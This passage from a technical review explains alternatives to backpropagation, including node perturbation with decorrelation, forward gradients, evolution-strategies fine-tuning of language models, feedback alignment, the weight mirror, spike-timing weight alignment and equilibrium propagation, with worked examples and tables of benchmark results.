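The table x*x*ᵀ holds the products of all pairs of converted inputs, and D is its diagonal. Subtracting D leaves only the products of different inputs. R starts as the identity, which leaves the inputs unchanged. If two inputs both equal 1 and α is 0.1, then after one update R subtracts a tenth of each input from the other, so both become 0.9. If the two inputs usually rise and fall together, further updates make R subtract more until their product averages zero. The procedure uses neither the loss nor the labels. Dalm and colleagues compare it to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring neurons suppress one another.

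The table gives the best test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with three hidden layers, in per cent.

| Rule | Without decorrelation | With decorrelation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard node perturbation | 32.2 | 42.1 | 9.9 |
| Activity differences | 32.9 | 44.4 | 11.5 |
| One layer at a time | 35.1 | 46.3 | 11.2 |
| Backpropagation | 51.5 | 54.3 | 2.8 |

Decorrelation thus adds 10 to 12 points to the perturbation rules, while the better estimators add at most 3 points without decorrelation and about 4 with it. Much of the gain may come from faster learning, because decorrelation raised the highest stable learning rate a hundredfold for the perturbation rules and tenfold for backpropagation.

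The best perturbation result, 46.3%, is about 5 points below plain backpropagation and 8 points below decorrelated backpropagation, which is the fairer comparison. On the training images, the gap is much wider, at 52.6% against 99.6%. A decorrelated network without hidden layers reached 40.2% with node perturbation and 40.9% with backpropagation, so hidden layers added about 6 points with the best perturbation rule and 13 points with backpropagation.

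The gap between node perturbation and plain backpropagation nearly closed on a task with few outputs, in which a network calculated the seven torques for a robot arm from 21 measurements of its joints. Node perturbation with activity differences and decorrelation had a test loss of 9.79, compared with 9.48 for plain backpropagation and 7.02 for decorrelated backpropagation. The small gap with plain backpropagation fits the theory, in which node perturbation's disadvantage grows with the number of outputs.

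Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and with one noise sample per update the decorrelated perturbation rules classified only about 2% of its test images correctly. With 100 samples, the standard rule reached 7.5%, activity differences 12.0% and the layer-by-layer rule 13.4%, close to the 14.5% of plain backpropagation. However, taking 100 samples for each of the network's six layers requires 600 noisy runs per image. Dalm and colleagues give no result for decorrelated backpropagation on this task, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to decorrelation. Backpropagation also generalized poorly here, since it reached 55.5% on the training images.

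### Exact slopes in random directions

A computer can also use forward gradients, a method that doesn't require measuring a loss difference. The computer picks a random direction and, in a single forward run, calculates how fast each activity, and finally the loss, would change along that direction.

The small network from the start of the report, whose exact slopes were −4 for neuron A and +1 for neuron B, illustrates the benefit. If the direction raises A and B at the same rate of 1, the output rises at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The slope of the loss at the output is −2, so the loss changes at a rate of −3. Measuring the same slope by adding noise of +0.1 to both neurons would give −2.89, because the loss is curved. If the direction instead raises A and lowers B, the exact rate is −5. Multiplying each rate by its direction gives the estimates (−3, −3) and (−5, +5), which average to the exact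 slopes, (−4, +1).

Forward gradients remove the small error from curvature but not the interference between neurons, so they do not solve the scaling problem. When Dalm and colleagues tried random directions in the weights on CIFAR-10, forward gradients performed poorly in the multilayer network, just as weight perturbation did.

The method has a possible counterpart in biology. Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses*, point out that a physical system that changes continuously already contains rates of change. A synapse could change in proportion to

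(input activity) × (rate of change of the receiving neuron's activity) × (rate of change of the reward)

The synapse would strengthen if the neuron's activity and the reward rose together while the input was active, and no separate run without perturbations would be needed. The reward would have to follow the activity almost immediately, though, unless the synapse had an eligibility trace.

### A quarter of a million losses

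To reduce the interference, Ren and colleagues gave different parts of the network their own losses. They cut the network into blocks of a few layers, each with its own classifier, and passed no error between blocks. Within each block, they assigned a separate loss to each group of neurons at each image patch. Their ImageNet network had 4 blocks, 1,024 patches and 64 groups, which makes 262,144 losses.

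All the losses in a block have the same value, because each depends on everything the block computes from the image, but their gradients differ. The gradient calculation for each loss includes only the noise in one patch and one group of 32 neurons, so the interference comes from dozens of random numbers instead of millions.

The table compares test accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. All the forward gradients in the table use random directions in the activities.

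| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the whole network | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Backpropagation within blocks, local losses | 66.2 | 45.6 |
| Forward gradients, local losses | 69.3 | 41.6 |
| Forward gradients, one loss | 40.3 | 1.2 |

Without local losses, networks trained with forward gradients learned almost nothing on ImageNet. Adding local losses brought the network within 22 points of backpropagation. The local losses account for about 18 of those points, which are lost even with exact gradients, and noise in the forward gradients accounts for only 4. Blocks trained to classify the image on their own do not learn features that are useful to later blocks, and this matters more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, forward gradients beat backpropagation on the test images. Backpropagation had fitted all the training images and forward gradients only 81% of them, so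 the noise may have limited overfitting.

As a model of the brain, the method loses much of perturbation's appeal. Each small group of neurons receives its own number, which is closer to vector feedback than to a single broadcast reward. The program computes each group's number by ignoring the noise in all other groups, but in a brain that noise would also affect the outcome. The network also uses the same weights for every patch of the image, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge is biologically implausible.

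### Tuning models with billions of weights

Several groups have fine-tuned large language models with weight perturbation, even though in the worst case it slows learning by a factor equal to the number of weights, which would make it useless for models this large. All of them started with models that had already been pretrained by backpropagation to predict text from a huge collection, then used weight perturbation to adapt them to a particular task.

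In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced MeZO, a method meant to save memory. Backpropagation has to store the activities of the forward pass, and in their tests it took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. MeZO measures the loss twice, first with a set of random numbers added to all the weights and then with the same numbers subtracted. It regenerates these numbers from a seed instead of storing them. On a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO came within 1 percentage point of backpropagation, or did better, on 7 of 11 language tasks. It took 20,000 updates where backpropagation took 625, a factor of 32 compared with a worst case of 13 billion, and each update was considerably faster.

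In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned models on rewards instead of known answers. Their method makes 30 copies of the model, adds different Gaussian noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a set of problems. It normalizes each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each copy's noise by its normalized score and moves the original weights by the average of the results. This is weight perturbation with the average score of the noisy copies as its baseline.

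The main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10.0% to 60.5%, and a related one with 7 billion improved from 31.2% to 66.8%. Standard reinforcement learning methods reached at most 32.5% and 55.1%, respectively. Those methods use backpropagation, but they too get only a reward for each answer, so the result does not show that perturbation can beat backpropagation when the right answer is available.

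### Why most of the noise does no harm

The worst-case theory assumes that the loss may curve in every direction. In Malladi and colleagues' analysis, the slowdown depends on the effective rank instead of the number of weights. The effective rank is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If the loss curved equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank would be 100, whether the model had a million weights or 10 billion. For the same reason, the linear network learned faster when its inputs varied in only 5 directions.

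Measuring the effective rank of a large model would take too much computation, so the evidence that it is low is indirect. Earlier studies found few strongly curved directions in trained networks, and others fine-tuned language models by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. MeZO also learned at about the same speed when it tuned a small set of added weights as when it tuned the whole model, which would be unexpected if learning speed depended on the number of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the success of small populations to low-dimensional curvature.

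Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated how much noise such an update contains. With d weights and N copies, the noise is about √(d/N) times as long as the movement along the gradient. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the ratio is about 15,000. But the noise spreads evenly over all directions. If the loss curved in only 100 of them, the noise within those 100 would be √(100/30), or about 1.8, times as long as the movement along the gradient, and the noise in the other directions would do no damage.

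Perturbation can improve a network even when the noise makes every copy worse. When Dailey and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, they reached a stage where all 30 noisy copies scored below the original in nearly every round, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original scores 80, a copy with slightly helpful noise scores 71 and one with slightly harmful noise scores 69. Both copies lose about 10 points to curvature, because random noise patterns with billions of entries have almost exactly the same length. Subtracting the copies' average score of 70 removes this shared loss and leaves +1 and −1, which show which direction is better.

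The update avoids most of the damage because it is about 11 times shorter, with their settings, than the noise in any single copy. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the update does about 120 times less. Larger populations reduce the damage further, but going beyond about 30 copies helped little. The harmless noise does accumulate over many updates. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Dailey and colleagues report that this drift matched the prediction for a random walk to within a few per cent.

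Smaller noise produced more perturbed copies that beat the original model, but the model learned more slowly. Tiny changes in the weights make the score on a fixed set of problems fluctuate, and these fluctuations hid the effect of small perturbations.

Populations smaller than 30 can also work. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with only two copies, once they stopped dividing the scores by their standard deviation. With two copies, that division always turns the scores into +1 and −1, so a chance difference of one problem counts as much as a large difference.

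### Learning from scratch

These explanations depend heavily on pretraining. Malladi and colleagues' theory assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on the task or a similar one. MeZO worked only with prompts, which phrase each task to resemble the text prediction the model has already learned. Backpropagation had assigned credit to billions of weights before perturbation began, so perturbation only adjusted abilities that the model largely had.

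Random changes alone can appear to improve a large pretrained model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes an experiment that generates many random variants of a pretrained model, keeps the best and combines their answers by voting. This did about as well as standard fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that useful specialists are common near the weights of a large pretrained model but extremely rare near those of a small one. But in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights, by adding random biases to the model's outputs and applying the same selection and voting. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from choosing among varied answers, so the gains are weak evidence for learning in the weights.

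Perturbation can train a network from random weights on an easy task. Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 weights on MNIST with 16 copies per update, and again the copies performed worse than the original while the original improved. Training a language model this way is much harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576 variants. They concluded that pretraining requires large populations and that methods like MeZO, which test one direction per update, are unsuitable for it.

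A language model trained by perturbation reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for one trained by backpropagation. This shows that perturbation can train a language model from scratch, given enough variants to test. The two models had different designs, so the comparison does not show that perturbation is the better training method.

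## Can errors travel back without copied weights?

Perturbation is slow because each neuron has to estimate its own slope from a result that all the other neurons also affected. A return path from the output could deliver that slope directly, but backpropagation needs return weights that match the forward ones. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and others showed that a network can learn with return weights that are random and never change, a method they called feedback alignment.

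### Random return weights

In the small network from the start of the report, backpropagation sent the output error of −2 back through the forward weights of 2 and −0.5, which gave slopes of −4 for A and +1 for B. If both return weights are 1 instead, A and B each receive −2, which has the right sign for A but the wrong sign for B. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update then lowers the loss from 2 to 1.52, while the exact slopes would lower it to 1.08.

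The feedback only has to meet a loose condition, which Lv and colleagues write as

eᵀWBe > 0 on average

Here e is the output error, W holds the forward weights and B holds the return weights. The condition means the signal the neurons receive is less than 90 degrees from the exact one. In the example, the left side is −2 × (2 × 1 − 0.5 × 1) × −2 = 6.

Random return weights would meet this condition only about half the time by luck. Feedback alignment works because the forward weights change until they agree with the return weights. A chain with an input of 1, one linear hidden neuron and one output shows how. Let w₁ be the weight into the hidden neuron, w₂ the weight from it to the output, and b the fixed return weight. The updates are

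Δw₁ = −ηbe

Δw₂ = −ηew₁

Multiplying the second line by b gives bΔw₂ = w₁Δw₁. If the steps are small, bw₂ − ½w₁² therefore stays constant during learning. When w₁ grows in size, bw₂ must rise too, which pushes w₂ towards the sign of b. The same holds for a linear network with a hidden layer of any width, with sums over all the weights replacing the two terms. If the weights start small, they must grow to produce a useful output, and this growth brings the forward weights into line with the feedback.

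Suppose w₁ starts at 0.1 and w₂ at −0.5, while the return weight b is 1 and the target is 1. Because b and w₂ have opposite signs, w₁ rises when it should fall, and the loss climbs from 0.55 to 0.71. But as w₁ grows, it pulls w₂ upwards, and w₂ becomes positive once w₁ passes about 1. From then on the feedback has the correct sign, and the chain reaches its target with w₁ at about 1.52 and w₂ at about 0.66.

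Arild Nøkland proposed direct feedback alignment in the same year. It sends the output error directly to each hidden layer through a separate random matrix, instead of passing it back through the layers one by one. In a network with ten outputs, each hidden neuron receives its own fixed mixture of the ten errors. Lv and colleagues say the method makes deeper networks easier to train.

### Where fixed feedback fails

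Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, has trouble with convolutional networks, very deep networks and networks with a narrow layer in the middle. Lansdell and colleagues tested the last case with a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into two neurons and then reconstructs them. The reconstruction loss was about 610 with backpropagation and 759 with feedback alignment, and feedback alignment did not separate the digits in the narrow layer at all. Two neurons probably leave the forward weights too little freedom to adapt to the feedback.

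An even smaller network can fail if a return weight has the wrong sign. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025), in *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, trained a chain of two simulated neurons to imitate a teacher chain with fixed weights. In about half the runs, the random return weight started with the wrong sign, and feedback alignment drove the weights away from their targets. The linear chain above could recover because any two weights whose product is 1 solve its task, so both can be positive or both negative. The nonlinear teacher probably did not allow that choice.

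In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and others tested several biologically motivated methods on harder image tasks. The methods generally struggled beyond simple benchmarks, according to *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers soon found that return weights need only share the signs of the forward weights to work well, and in 2020 Julien Launay and others used direct feedback alignment to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) notes that methods that adjust the return weights during training had also scaled to ImageNet by 2019. The 2018 failures are therefore evidence against fixed random feedback in certain architectures, but much weaker evidence against return paths in general.

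### Using noise to learn the return path

Lansdell and colleagues use node perturbation to train the return weights instead of the forward ones. They adjust the return weights so that the error each neuron receives through them is closer to the slope that node perturbation estimates. They then use that error to change the forward weights.

If A and B in the small network receive noise of ±0.1, the four possible noise combinations give slopes for A of about −2.9, −4.7, −5.3 and −3.1. Dividing each by the output error of −2 gives return weights of about 1.4, 2.3, 2.7 and 1.6. The return weights average 2 for A, the same as its forward weight, and −0.5 for B, and no synapse has to copy another's strength to reach these values.

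Noise slows learning less this way because the return weights are useful for more than one example. If the next example has an output error of +1, the slopes for A and B change to +2 and −0.5, but the right return weights are still 2 and −0.5. Noisy runs on thousands of examples can all improve the same few return weights. Node perturbation also averages over examples, but it does so in the forward weights, which must change in tiny steps so that the noise can cancel. With a separate return path, the averaging happens in the return weights, so the forward weights can change in much larger steps.

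Lansdell and colleagues proved that if the forward weights stay fixed, the return weights converge to them as the noise shrinks. The proof covers nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and linear networks of any depth. In simulations, where both sets of weights changed together, the smallest noise did not always give the best match, because the return weights had to keep up with the changing forward weights.

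In the network with the narrow layer, learned feedback reached a loss of 515, compared with 610 for plain backpropagation. Part of this advantage came from the noise, since adding noise to backpropagation lowered its loss to 537. Noise did not improve feedback alignment. The table shows the test accuracies of a convolutional network, in per cent. The methods in the last two rows send feedback directly from the output to each hidden layer.

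| Feedback | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 76.9 | 51.2 |
| Learned from noise | 74.8 | 48.1 |
| Fixed and random | 72.4 | 47.3 |

On CIFAR-100, learning the feedback added less than a percentage point. Lansdell and colleagues also trained the return weights with exact slopes instead of noisy ones, which gave 75.3% on CIFAR-10. Noise therefore accounts for only about 0.5 of the 2.1 points that separate the method from backpropagation. Most of the rest probably comes from using one fixed table of return weights per layer, since the exact slopes in a nonlinear network depend on the image.

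### The weight mirror

In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and others proposed the weight mirror, which does not need the loss. It adds noise to one layer and correlates that noise with the summed inputs of the next layer. Suppose A and B have forward weights of 2 and −0.5. If both receive +0.1, the output changes by 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Multiplying this by A's noise and dividing by the variance of 0.01 gives 1.5. Averaged over all four combinations of ±0.1 noise, the result is 2 for A and −0.5 for B, which matches the forward weights.

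This is much easier to measure than a change in the loss because only one layer of noise contributes to it. A neuron's effect on the final output may depend on everything downstream, but the weight is the same for every input, so *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) pools the measurements from all inputs into one estimate.

The difficulty is finding a time to make the measurement. Akrout's method has a separate phase in which one layer at a time is noisy, which Lansdell and colleagues consider a strong assumption. *BioGrad* (2021) places the phase in simulated sleep, when random inputs drive a network of spiking neurons and a Hebbian rule changes the return weights. A decay term in the rule keeps these weights from growing out of control.

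An older method, proposed by Kolen and Pollack in 1994, needs no noise. The forward and return synapses make identical changes and also shrink by the same small fraction at each update. The identical changes don't affect the difference between the two weights, so the shrinking gradually removes it. If the weights start at 2 and −2 and shrink by 1% per update, their difference falls from 4 to about 0.2 after 300 updates. Both synapses connect the same two cells, so they could in principle compute the same change from the activity at one end and the error at the other. Gierlich and colleagues object that real synapses would never make identical changes, and that the method only replaces the transport of weights with the transport of weight updates.

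### Noise in the directions that activity uses

Learning the return weights still takes many noisy runs in a large network. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, reduce the number of runs by adding noise only in directions that the network's activity already uses. Because neurons in a layer do not vary independently, most of the variation in a layer of 1,000 neurons may lie along 50 patterns, each a combination of neurons that rise and fall together. These patterns span a space that neuroscientists call a neural manifold. In brain recordings, spontaneous activity and trial-to-trial variability also lie in such a space.

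The gradient tends to lie in the same space as the activity because each update adds to a neuron's incoming weights a multiple of the activity pattern it received. If two neurons are always equally active, their outgoing weights receive equal updates, so the learned part of those weights gives both neurons the same influence on the output. Raising one neuron's activity and lowering the other's by the same amount then affects the output only through the random initial weights. Kang and colleagues confirmed in a trained convolutional network that the gradients had moved into the space of the activity, although capturing the gradients took more patterns than capturing the activity.

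The method finds the main patterns with principal component analysis, a standard way to list the directions in which data vary most. It then multiplies each pattern by a random number, adds the sum to the activity as noise, and measures how every output changes. The return weights, which carry output errors back to the hidden neurons, slowly move towards the average product of each neuron's noise and each output's change.

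#### How well the estimate points

Let g be the exact gradient for a layer of n neurons, and suppose the return weights are an average over k noisy runs. For small noise, the signal they deliver is

ĝ = Ŝg

where Ŝ is the average of ξξᵀ over the k runs, and ξ is the list of noise values. With independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every neuron, Ŝ averages to a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ĝ averages to g.

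As with node perturbation in one layer, a single run has a random error whose average squared length is n + 1 times that of g. Averaging over k runs divides this by k. The squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is the share of ĝ's squared length that lies along g. If the random error is roughly at right angles to g, this share is

1/(1 + (n + 1)/k) = k/(k + n + 1)

Now restrict the noise to d directions, and let α be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within them. Inside this smaller space, the estimate behaves as it would in a network of d neurons, so its squared cosine with the inner part of the gradient is k/(k + d + 1). The inner part has a squared cosine of α with the whole gradient. Multiplying the two gives

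αk/(k + d + 1)

For 1,000 neurons and 10 runs, independent noise gives 10/1,011, or about 0.01. If 50 directions hold 60% of the gradient, restricted noise gives 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.10. Restricting the noise reduces the angle between the estimate and the gradient from 84 degrees to 72. The table extends the example to other numbers of runs.

| Noisy runs | Squared cosine, independent noise | Squared cosine, restricted noise |
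|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.397 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.597 |

Restricted noise cannot exceed α, because it gives no information about the rest of the gradient. Independent noise overtakes restricted noise after about 1,370 runs. But the forward weights keep changing, so old runs go out of date, and a large network may never have enough recent ones.

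The choice of directions matters more than their number. Fifty random directions would hold only about 5% of the gradient, and the squared cosine after 10 runs would be 0.008, slightly worse than with independent noise. With few runs, the method helps only if α is larger than d/n.

For the same total amount of noise, restricted noise also makes the part of each step along the true gradient longer by a factor of αn/d, which is 12 in the example. Kang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate to get the same effect with independent noise often made training unstable.

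#### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 16,384 neurons in its first hidden layer and restricted that layer's noise to 512 directions. The network came close to backpropagation's accuracy and did much better than with independent noise or direct feedback alignment. It kept its advantage over independent noise when they updated the return weights less often. As they widened the network from about 3,000 weights to 186 million, the number of directions in its activity grew slowly. This is encouraging for larger networks, though all of these networks learned the same fairly simple task.

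The ImageNet experiments used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Sending the output error directly to every layer was unstable or much less accurate, probably because one table of return weights cannot describe how early layers affect the output for every image. The experiments therefore used the weight mirror, which passes the error back one layer at a time. Restricted noise again gave significantly higher accuracy than independent noise, but clearly lower accuracy than backpropagation.

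The cosine formula doesn't explain this second success, because on ImageNet independent noise sometimes pointed closer to the true gradient than restricted noise did. This happened because each return path had fewer numbers to learn under independent noise and received an update with every batch. Restricted noise still gave longer steps along the gradient, and Kang and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy to those longer steps.

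Networks trained with backpropagation most closely matched behaviour and recordings from the monkey visual system, followed by those trained with restricted noise and then independent noise. This is weak evidence about how brains learn, because more accurate networks may match the visual system better whatever rule trained them.

A third test used weight perturbation in a recurrent network of 128 neurons that had to remember and then repeat five symbols. Perturbations built from the network's own activity patterns worked better than those built from a random set of directions of the same size. This test used only the loss, while the image networks needed the change in every output or in the next layer. A brain that received only a reward could not use the image version as it stands.

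The method has other limitations. A second graphics processor updated the list of activity patterns, and the output layer always learned with exact gradients. Kang and colleagues point out that some biologically plausible circuits can find such patterns, but their method does not include one. Still, they offer an interesting hypothesis, that fluctuations shared between neurons may help a circuit learn instead of merely limiting its precision.

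### Matching two synapses by the timing of spikes

Spiking neurons offer another way to measure a forward weight. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019) presents a spiking network that estimates the effect of one neuron on another and uses that estimate to set the return weight. The network beat feedback alignment on several image tasks, including CIFAR-10. Ahmad, Ambrogioni and van Gerven (2020), in *Overcoming the Weight Transport Problem via Spike-Timing-Dependent Weight Inference*, inferred the weights more accurately from spike times alone. Both methods need periods of special stimulation, according to Gierlich and colleagues.

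Gierlich and colleagues developed spike-based alignment learning, a rule that can in principle run during normal activity. They published it in *Nature Communications* in September 2026. The rule extends their group's earlier work on neurons modeled by their firing rates. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* reports that this earlier work used noise to learn matching connections in 2024.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, excite each other and also fire at random. If the synapse from A to B is the stronger one, B tends to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Each synapse has access to both cells' spikes, so it can detect the imbalance. Unlike ordinary spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the rule weakens a synapse when its receiving cell fires after its sending cell and strengthens it when the order is reversed. The change is largest for spikes that are close together.

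Suppose B typically fires 5 milliseconds after A, A fires 10 milliseconds after B, and the size of the change decays with the delay between spikes, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The synapse from A to B changes by −0.61 for the first pair and +0.37 for the second, so it weakens by 0.24. For the synapse from B to A, the order of each pair is reversed, so it strengthens by 0.24. The changes stop when the two synapses are equally strong. If only the return synapse follows the rule, its strength changes until it matches that of the forward synapse, as backpropagation requires.

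The rule depends on noise, because without random firing a weak synapse might never affect the timing of a spike. It compares the actual effects of the synapses instead of their nominal strengths, so it also corrects for differences between cells. In a seven-neuron network that needed equal weights in both directions, the rule repaired random mismatches between the weights and restored accuracy to that of a network with no mismatches. The Kolen–Pollack method did worse, and when the synapses also differed in how they learned, its weight decay did more harm than good.

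In the chain of two neurons where feedback alignment had failed, the new rule performed as well as copied weights. When the return weight began with the wrong sign, the forward weight moved in the wrong direction for the first five epochs, until the return weight changed sign.

Gierlich and colleagues also tested the rule on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and photographs of house numbers. Backpropagation was the most accurate on all three and feedback alignment the least. The new rule fell between them and was slightly more accurate than the Kolen–Pollack method and the 2019 spiking method. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* describes the rule as matching existing approaches, but the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) notes that backpropagation remains the most accurate.

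The image test was less biological than the other two. A conventional network learned the forward weights, and before each pass through the data a separate spiking network learned the return weights for the last three layers. The test shows that the rule can align large sets of weights, but not that a single spiking network can learn both sets at once. The rule also requires each pair of neurons to be connected in both directions, which cortical neurons often are not.

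### Noise that the network already needs

Ikemoto's July 2026 paper removes the separate noise phase by using neurons that cannot work without noise. Each neuron compares its input with two random thresholds and fires only if the input lies between them. The network runs 64 times on each input and averages the results. The same runs also show how each neuron's firing varies with the summed inputs of the next layer, so they provide a weight mirror without extra forward runs. They also provide an estimate of each neuron's slope. With both estimates, the network can pass errors back layer by layer.

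The table gives the final mean squared error for networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve.

| Rule | Error |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.00057 |
| Errors through estimated weights | 0.00056 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.00081 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.00084 |
| Node perturbation | 0.0266 |

Another rule correlated each neuron's firing directly with the loss and ended with an error of 0.035. More runs per input did not help, so the rule was not limited by too few samples. Reducing everything downstream to one number loses information about how the neurons interact, which distorts the estimates.

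Ikemoto also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. With two hidden layers, the method reached 88.7% accuracy and backpropagation reached 89.1%. With four, they reached 86.3% and 88.2%. The gap grew because noise from early layers makes the neurons in later layers fluctuate together, which mixes up the estimates of their weights. For example, if A and B in the small network always had the same noise, the weight mirror would estimate 1.5 for both, the sum of their true weights of 2 and −0.5. Ikemoto reduced the problem by repeating the same noise in the earlier layers while measuring a later one, which raised accuracy with four hidden layers to 87.1%.

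This seems to conflict with the work of Kang and colleagues, who introduce shared noise on purpose. In both cases, shared noise gives an estimate of the gradient multiplied by the pattern of the noise. The multiplication does little harm if the gradient lies mostly within that pattern. Kang and colleagues ensure this condition holds, but accidental correlations may not satisfy it.

Ikemoto presents the method mainly as a design for digital hardware and says its learning mechanism is not meant to model biological circuits. The test set was also small, and it is unclear whether the method would work in much deeper networks.

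### Separate excitation and inhibition

Almost all of these networks let a neuron excite some cells and inhibit others, contrary to Dale's law. In a June 2026 paper, Yamada and colleagues split every layer into an excitatory and an inhibitory population and kept all the weights at or above zero. The wiring determines the sign of each connection, which is excitatory between populations of the same type and inhibitory between populations of different types. This takes about four times as many weights as an ordinary network of the same width.

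They trained it with error diffusion, a rule Kaneko proposed around 2000 for two-class tasks. To extend it to ten classes, they assigned each hidden neuron to one output in rotation. Neurons 1, 11 and 21 receive the error of the first output, neurons 2, 12 and 22 that of the second, and so on. The feedback is fixed but not random, and is a coarse kind of vector feedback because many neurons share each signal.

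The network reached 96.7% on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for direct feedback alignment without the sign constraint. The constraint seems to reduce accuracy more on the harder task, although the two methods also used different feedback. Much of the success depended on adjustments to the rule. On CIFAR-10, each output should stay low for nine images out of ten, so the raw errors mostly push it down. Subtracting the average error for each class removes this bias, and without that step accuracy fell to 13.8%.

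Yamada and colleagues also used the rule in reinforcement learning, where a separate algorithm turned rewards into errors at the output. The constrained network scored an average of 5,494 at controlling a simulated running animal, about the same as direct feedback alignment (5,581) and higher than backpropagation (3,520). In Craftax, a game that involves exploration and long sequences of actions, backpropagation scored 27.0, the constrained network 20.9 and direct feedback alignment 19.8.

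## Can a network's own activity carry the error?

Learned return weights can bring the right error to a neuron, but the neuron still has to keep that error separate from its ordinary activity. Several families of models instead let feedback change the neuron's activity and use the change as the error. A synapse then only has to compare the activity with and without feedback, or compare the activity with a prediction of it.

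### Comparing two settled states

Contrastive Hebbian learning, which dates from around 1990, is a two-phase method for networks whose neurons connect in both directions. The network settles once with only the input fixed, and again with the outputs also fixed at their targets. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of its two neurons' activities in the second state minus that product in the first. If the outputs were already right, the two states are the same and the weights don't change. The rule is local, but Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) point out in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* that methods which fix the outputs do not generally follow the gradient of any loss.

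Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, introduced, solves this by only nudging the outputs towards their targets. It applies to networks that settle by moving downhill on some quantity, called the energy. For one input x, one hidden neuron h and one output y, all linear, a suitable energy is

E = ½h² + ½y² − w₁xh − w₂hy

This is a small case of the formula in *Equilibrium Propagation for Memristor-Based Recurrent Neural Networks*. The energy is lowest when h = w₁x + w₂y and y = w₂h. The weight w₂ appears in both equations, so the connection between h and y is equally strong in both directions.

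Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 0.75 and w₂ is 0.5. The network settles with h at 1 and y at 0.5. If the target is 1.5, the loss C = ½(y − 1.5)² is 0.5. To nudge the output, we add βC to the energy, where β is the strength of the nudge. With β at 0.25, the network settles again with h at 1.125 and y at 0.75. The output has moved a quarter of the way to the target, and the hidden neuron has moved too. Each weight then changes by

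Δw = (η/β) × (product in the nudged state − product in the free state)

For w₁, the products are 1.125 and 1, so the weight rises by 0.5η. For w₂, they are about 0.844 and 0.5, so it rises by 1.375η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two changes lower the loss from 0.5 to about 0.21. The table compares the updates from several nudges with the exact gradient, leaving out η.

| States compared | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
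|---|---|---|
| Free and nudged, β = 0.25 | 0.500 | 1.375 |
| Free and nudged, β = 0.01 | 0.658 | 1.653 |
| Nudged both ways, β = ±0.25 | 0.750 | 1.688 |
| Nudged both ways, β = ±0.1 | 0.679 | 1.672 |
| Exact gradient | 0.667 | 1.667 |

Nudging the output first towards the target and then away from it cancels most of the error from using a finite nudge. Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues used this method to train larger networks in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (2021). Contrastive Hebbian learning would change the two weights in the right directions, by amounts proportional to 0.5 and 1.75. But that makes the second change 3.5 times the first, whereas following the gradient would make it 2.5 times.

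The rule matches the gradient because the total energy, F = E + βC, is flat at a settled state. A slight shift in the activities therefore leaves F unchanged. If β increases slightly, the settled value of F rises at the rate C. If w₂ increases slightly, it rises at the rate −hy. Differentiating by β and then by w₂ gives the same result as the other way round, so

slope of C with respect to w₂ = slope of −hy with respect to β

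The left side is the slope that gradient descent needs. The right side compares the product hy in two states with slightly different nudges, which the synapse measures.

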